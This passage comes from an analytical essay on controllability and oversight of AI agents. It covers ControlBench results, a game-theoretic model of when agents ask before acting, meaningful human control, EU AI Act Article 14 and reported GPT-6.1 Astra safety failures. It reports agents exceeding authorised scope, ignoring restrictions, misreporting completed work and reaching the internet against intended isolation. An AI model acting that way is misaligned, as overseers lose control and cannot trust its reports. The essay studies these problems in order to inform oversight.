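The control with the widest range is therefore also the most weakly enforced. This is awkward for the operator, who wants an AI agent mainly for work too varied to govern with a list.

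### Whether controllability is separate from alignment

Developers mostly try to make AI systems safe by training them to follow people's preferences and safety rules. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is not enough, because a system that usually behaves well may still fail to yield when someone with authority tells it to stop. They call a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it is running, and if it remains as useful as usual when nobody sends such a signal. They list five requirements:

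- Authority: signals of higher rank prevail over the user's task and the agent's own plans.
- Interruptibility: a stop signal halts the whole course of action in time, including any part the agent has delegated.
- Runtime enforceability: controls bind the system while it is in use, for example by blocking an action, and don't depend only on earlier training.
- Persistence: a control stays in force through long tasks and conversations.
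- Auditability: records allow people to check afterwards what the system did and which controls applied.

Most of these conditions concern the operator's second question, whether a change holds. None concerns the third, so a system could meet all five and still faithfully carry out a foolish order. The usefulness condition is also weaker than support in the working definition, because it covers only the times when nobody is using a control. The operator also needs to know what still works after she has used one.

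To test current agents, Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a benchmark of 900 tasks, with 150 in each of six risk categories. The categories include gathering information about an organisation's internal systems and tampering with software that others rely on. Each task has an objective, a condition such as a restriction or a stop signal, a behaviour the condition forbids, and a criterion for judging the outcome. Language models generated and filtered the candidate tasks, and people revised them and chose the final set. The agents worked in isolated test environments containing fake passwords. An agent failed a task if it made material progress toward the forbidden behaviour.

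The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use tools, with GPT-5.2 as the model. It failed 63% of the tasks on its own, 58% with publicly available safety skills (packaged instructions and checks), and 59% with a system that selects skills automatically. On tasks that involved gathering internal information, the three rates were 93%, 90% and 91%. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction and added cautionary language but still made progress toward the forbidden result.

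These figures are high partly because Li and colleagues chose tasks in which an agent was likely to go wrong, so they don't show how often agents ignore restrictions in ordinary work. The small improvement from the added skills is also hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the plain agent had 15 minutes per task and up to eight retries, while the other two had ten minutes and five retries. Some of the improvement may come from these tighter limits, which gave the other two agents less opportunity to go wrong.

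The main results also combine different kinds of control signal, so they don't show whether the agents ignored stop signals more often than restrictions. None of the three set-ups guaranteed that a stop signal would stop the agent. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about controls like the operator's written instruction than about her stop button or the bank's list.

Li and colleagues argue that controllability is a separate problem from alignment. Alignment concerns how a system tends to behave by default, while controllability concerns whether people can still halt or redirect it when that default is unsafe, disputed or not good enough. They are answering the objection that the failures described above only show incomplete alignment, and that better training would fix them by teaching a model to respect restrictions and defer to its overseers.

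The reply is right that the two concepts are distinct. The polar scientist's sealed kitchen served her well until she developed an allergy, though nobody could ever adjust it. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant can be harmful and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. But the benchmark doesn't separate the two properties, since a model that had learned to take restrictions seriously would score well on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safety tests of one of the company's models, even puts its section on "Obeying Restrictions" under "Alignment".

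For an overseer, it may matter more whether a control depends on the model's cooperation. Better training can make the written instruction more reliable, but the bank's list works no matter how badly the model was trained. Li and colleagues propose more controls like the bank's list, using a software layer between an agent and its tools that would check each action, track which restrictions were in force, and pause or end the task when necessary. They present this as a design goal and haven't built it. They acknowledge that the layer could block useful work, interrupt people needlessly, and raise disputes about who may override it.

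### An agent that can act or ask

The purchasing system told to ask before large orders must itself recognise when to ask. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study what would give an agent good reasons to ask. In their model, an existing AI system proposes an action at each step. The agent then chooses whether to act on the proposal or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee.

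| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

The human can't intervene when the agent acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations in which forcing the agent to stop would be impractical or impossible. The proposed action may go ahead whichever option the human chooses, so in Garrabrant's terms she can't ensure a correction, and her safety depends on the agent's incentives.

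The main theorem says that, under two assumptions, an agent that does at least as well for itself by acting as by asking will not make the human worse off by acting. It applies to a change from asking to acting in a single situation. The first assumption is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, in which the values of the two players split up as follows:

V(agent) = Φ + U(agent)
V(human) = Φ + U(human)

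Each V is the total future reward a player can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Both players share the term Φ, called the potential. U(agent) depends only on how the human behaves, and U(human) only on how the agent behaves. The second assumption is that U(human) does not fall when the agent stops asking and acts, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The proof takes three steps:

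1. The agent's switch to acting doesn't lower V(agent). U(agent) stays the same, because the human hasn't changed her behaviour, so Φ can't have fallen.
2. By the second assumption, U(human) hasn't fallen either.
3. V(human) is the sum of these two terms, so the human is at least as well off as before.

Suppose that acting alone raises Φ by 2, because an order goes out sooner, and raises U(human) by 0.5, because the operator has one fewer interruption. The system gains 2 and the operator gains 2.5. But suppose she learns about the company's suppliers from being asked, and losing that knowledge means U(human) falls by 3 overall. The system still gains 2, but she loses 1. The second assumption excludes this case, which is realistic because people can lose skills when an AI system does the work for them.

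The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards. The theorem then adds little, because anything that benefits one of them benefits the other by definition. It is more informative when their interests differ, and Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for that case. If each player's reward at every step is a shared amount plus a private amount no larger than κ, the agent's switch to acting can cost the human at most

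4κ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40. In one of their experiments, which uses this γ, an unsafe move costs 50. A private interest that looks negligible at each step can therefore permit a loss almost as large as an accident, although this is the worst case and the actual loss may be much smaller.

If the system's interests conflict outright with the operator's, the theorem gives no protection. For example, a developer might reward the purchasing system for completed orders. If the system places an unnecessary order without asking, it gets 3 and the operator gets −2. If it asks and she oversees, she cancels the order and both get 0. No potential Φ fits these payoffs, because the system's incentives require Φ to be 3 lower when she cancels the order than when it goes ahead, while hers require it to be 2 higher.

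Overman and Bayati tested the game with shared rewards that penalised unsafe actions heavily and asking or overseeing slightly. In a simulated grid, they trained a system to reach a goal and then put lava on its route. The simulated overseer could detect danger but had no information about the goal, so its corrections were random safe moves. After the system and the overseer trained together, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, with interventions on about 28% of steps.

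The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant had tools and an ambiguous request, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On average, the trained agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the overseer checked 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. However, the overseer was also a language model, trained on the same reward as the agent, and the designers had built the risk of each step into the scenarios. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but not how the agent would fare with an operator who is tired, busy or pursuing a goal that the reward leaves out. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

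### Meaningful human control

An agent whose rewards match an overseer's might still respond to the wrong things in a situation the rewards didn't cover. Philosophers have approached this problem through the idea of meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed into two conditions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe them as follows:

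- Tracking: the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that if the reasons had been different, the behaviour would have been different too.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

The sealed kitchen fails the tracking condition even when the food suits the scientist, because it would have served the same lunch if she had been allergic to it. Tracking resembles Kelley's idea that a result can be sensitive to a person's aim. It differs from the working definition because a system could track someone's reasons without her ever touching a control. Tracing requires that someone understand the system well enough to answer for what it does, which the working definition does not. An operator might be able to adjust a system very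 well by trial and error even if nobody, including her, understood it that well.

Whether a system tracks human reasons depends on which reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons close to an action, such as a driver's reason to brake now, from more distant ones, such as her plan to get home safely even if it takes longer. A self-driving car can respond to every reason to brake, merge or give way and still drive in a way that doesn't fit her plan.

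Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that handles a researcher's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a scheduling conflict or a marginal topic. Most of the people it turns away are students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The researcher is committed to mentoring and would object to this pattern, but she could have approved each refusal without noticing it.

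### Oversight before and after the agent acts

The secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If the researcher spent one minute checking each of 40 messages an hour, she would lose 40 minutes of every hour and might as well answer many of them herself. If she reacted only to weekly totals, she would find some problems after the damage was done. Baum and colleagues conclude that oversight of such agents should rely more on what people do before and after the agent acts, and less on watching it live.

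Baum and colleagues draw on Thomas Sheridan's account, in which a supervisor plans a task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring is hard to sustain because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies, and it uses up the time that automation was supposed to save. Planning, teaching and learning don't have this drawback, so Baum and colleagues put most of the effort into those three.

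Before the agent starts, its principal (the person it works for) writes what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which for the researcher might include the following:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep the correspondence up to date |
| Limits of authority | Don't forward unpublished manuscripts |
| Considerations | Give weight to mentoring students |
| Triggers for handing a matter back | Ask when a request is unusual or much depends on it |

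Afterwards she reviews what the agent did over many messages and revises the agenda. She may realize from the refusals that she never wrote down her commitment to mentoring because she took it for granted. This process works only if the agenda allows for reasons with exceptions as well as fixed rules, she can read the records, and her revisions take effect in time for the next round. Baum and colleagues say that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if developers can't yet meet these conditions for it.

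The definitions also require the principal to answer for the agenda. If the secretary sends a manuscript to the wrong person, the researcher has to explain why the agenda and her inspections were adequate, even if she couldn't have foreseen that particular message. Having to answer for it doesn't mean she deserves blame.

The argument is convincing for harms that build up gradually, which live monitoring tends to miss. It is less convincing for sudden harms, since inspecting a log later cannot recall a confidential manuscript that has already been sent. For such cases, Baum and colleagues keep live intervention as a complement to the agenda, with triggers that determine when it happens. But people have to choose the triggers in advance, and they may fail to anticipate the most dangerous event.

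An incident at OpenAI shows why live monitoring is still needed even when limits are set beforehand. On 20 September 2026, an experimental agent in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work without internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Live monitoring is easier to justify in training, though, because an interruption there doesn't leave a customer without a service.

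Inspection also depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and co-authors in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The researcher should therefore inspect the mail server's log as well as the secretary's summary of its week. It might be sensible for her to divide her effort according to what she can undo. She can leave a declined meeting for Friday's inspection, because she can still invite the student, but she needs a barrier or a person in place before the secretary sends out a manuscript.

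### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. A system that only buys office supplies would not normally count as high-risk, but it would if the company also used it to rank job applicants.

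The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state. The working definition overlaps with these duties only in part:

| Part of the working definition | What Article 14 demands | What it omits |
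|---|---|---|
| Adjusting aspects on purpose | Means to stop the system and override its output | Means to change how it will decide next time |
| Support from the system | A safe state after a stop | That other corrections last and leave the rest of the system working |
| Serving the controller's goals | Fewer risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The overseer's own goals |

Suppose the system rejects a good applicant because of a gap in her employment, and the overseer reverses the decision. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to do this. The system may still reject the next applicant with a similar gap, because the reversal changed one output but not how the system ranks applicants. Other articles of the Act, such as those on risk management and accuracy, may require the provider to fix this, but the oversight duty doesn't itself give the overseer the means to fix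 it.

Article 14's omission of the overseer's goals is easier to defend. A company might want to fill a post quickly and cheaply, and the law exists partly to protect applicants from how the company pursues that goal. Article 14 also requires some things that the working definition doesn't, such as understanding and awareness of over-reliance, which are closer to the tracing condition.

It is less clear whether the Article suits AI agents. Baum and colleagues say that the usual models of human oversight come from systems where a person can step in at identifiable moments. They note that Article 14 also requires overseers to be able to watch for "unexpected performance", which they interpret as covering patterns across many of an agent's actions. That reading is plausible, and it would mean that an overseer should be able to detect behavior like the student refusals. Because oversight measures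 must be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context, Baum and colleagues think only a case-by-case assessment can settle whether a hard-to-inspect agent violates the Article.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already subject to EU safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

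### GPT-6.1 Astra and its authorised scope

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits people had set for it. The company had planned to launch it in October as a model that could do complex work with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

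A limit on a model's scope is an adjustment like the operator's written instruction. People could set the limit on purpose, but the model did not reliably support it, so the difficulty lay with the operator's second question. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, which suggests that it fell short but did not fail completely. The press reports give no failure rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the model exceeded its limits in one task out of ten or one out of a thousand.

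The inaccurate reports made the problem worse. An overseer who relies on the model's reports to judge whether a limit has held will overestimate how well it holds, especially in the cases that matter.

The model had improved in another respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes progress against what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training for one may have changed the other, as training on insecure code changed how models talked about marriage, but OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. A model that gives up less easily also gets further into its tasks, so it may meet more situations in which it ought to ask.

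Like the unreleased version, the earlier GPT-6 Astra had this weakness. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, the model sometimes went beyond a scope that testers had stated explicitly, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

OpenAI did keep control over whether the public got the model, and it exercised that control. On 17 November 2026 it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers OpenAI's claims about the new model's professional work but gives no results on whether it stays within its scope. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. Like the bank's list of suppliers, that restriction is meant to work without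 the model's cooperation. It is easier to impose on a model in training than on a released agent that needs the internet to do its job, and users of such an agent still have to rely largely on written instructions.
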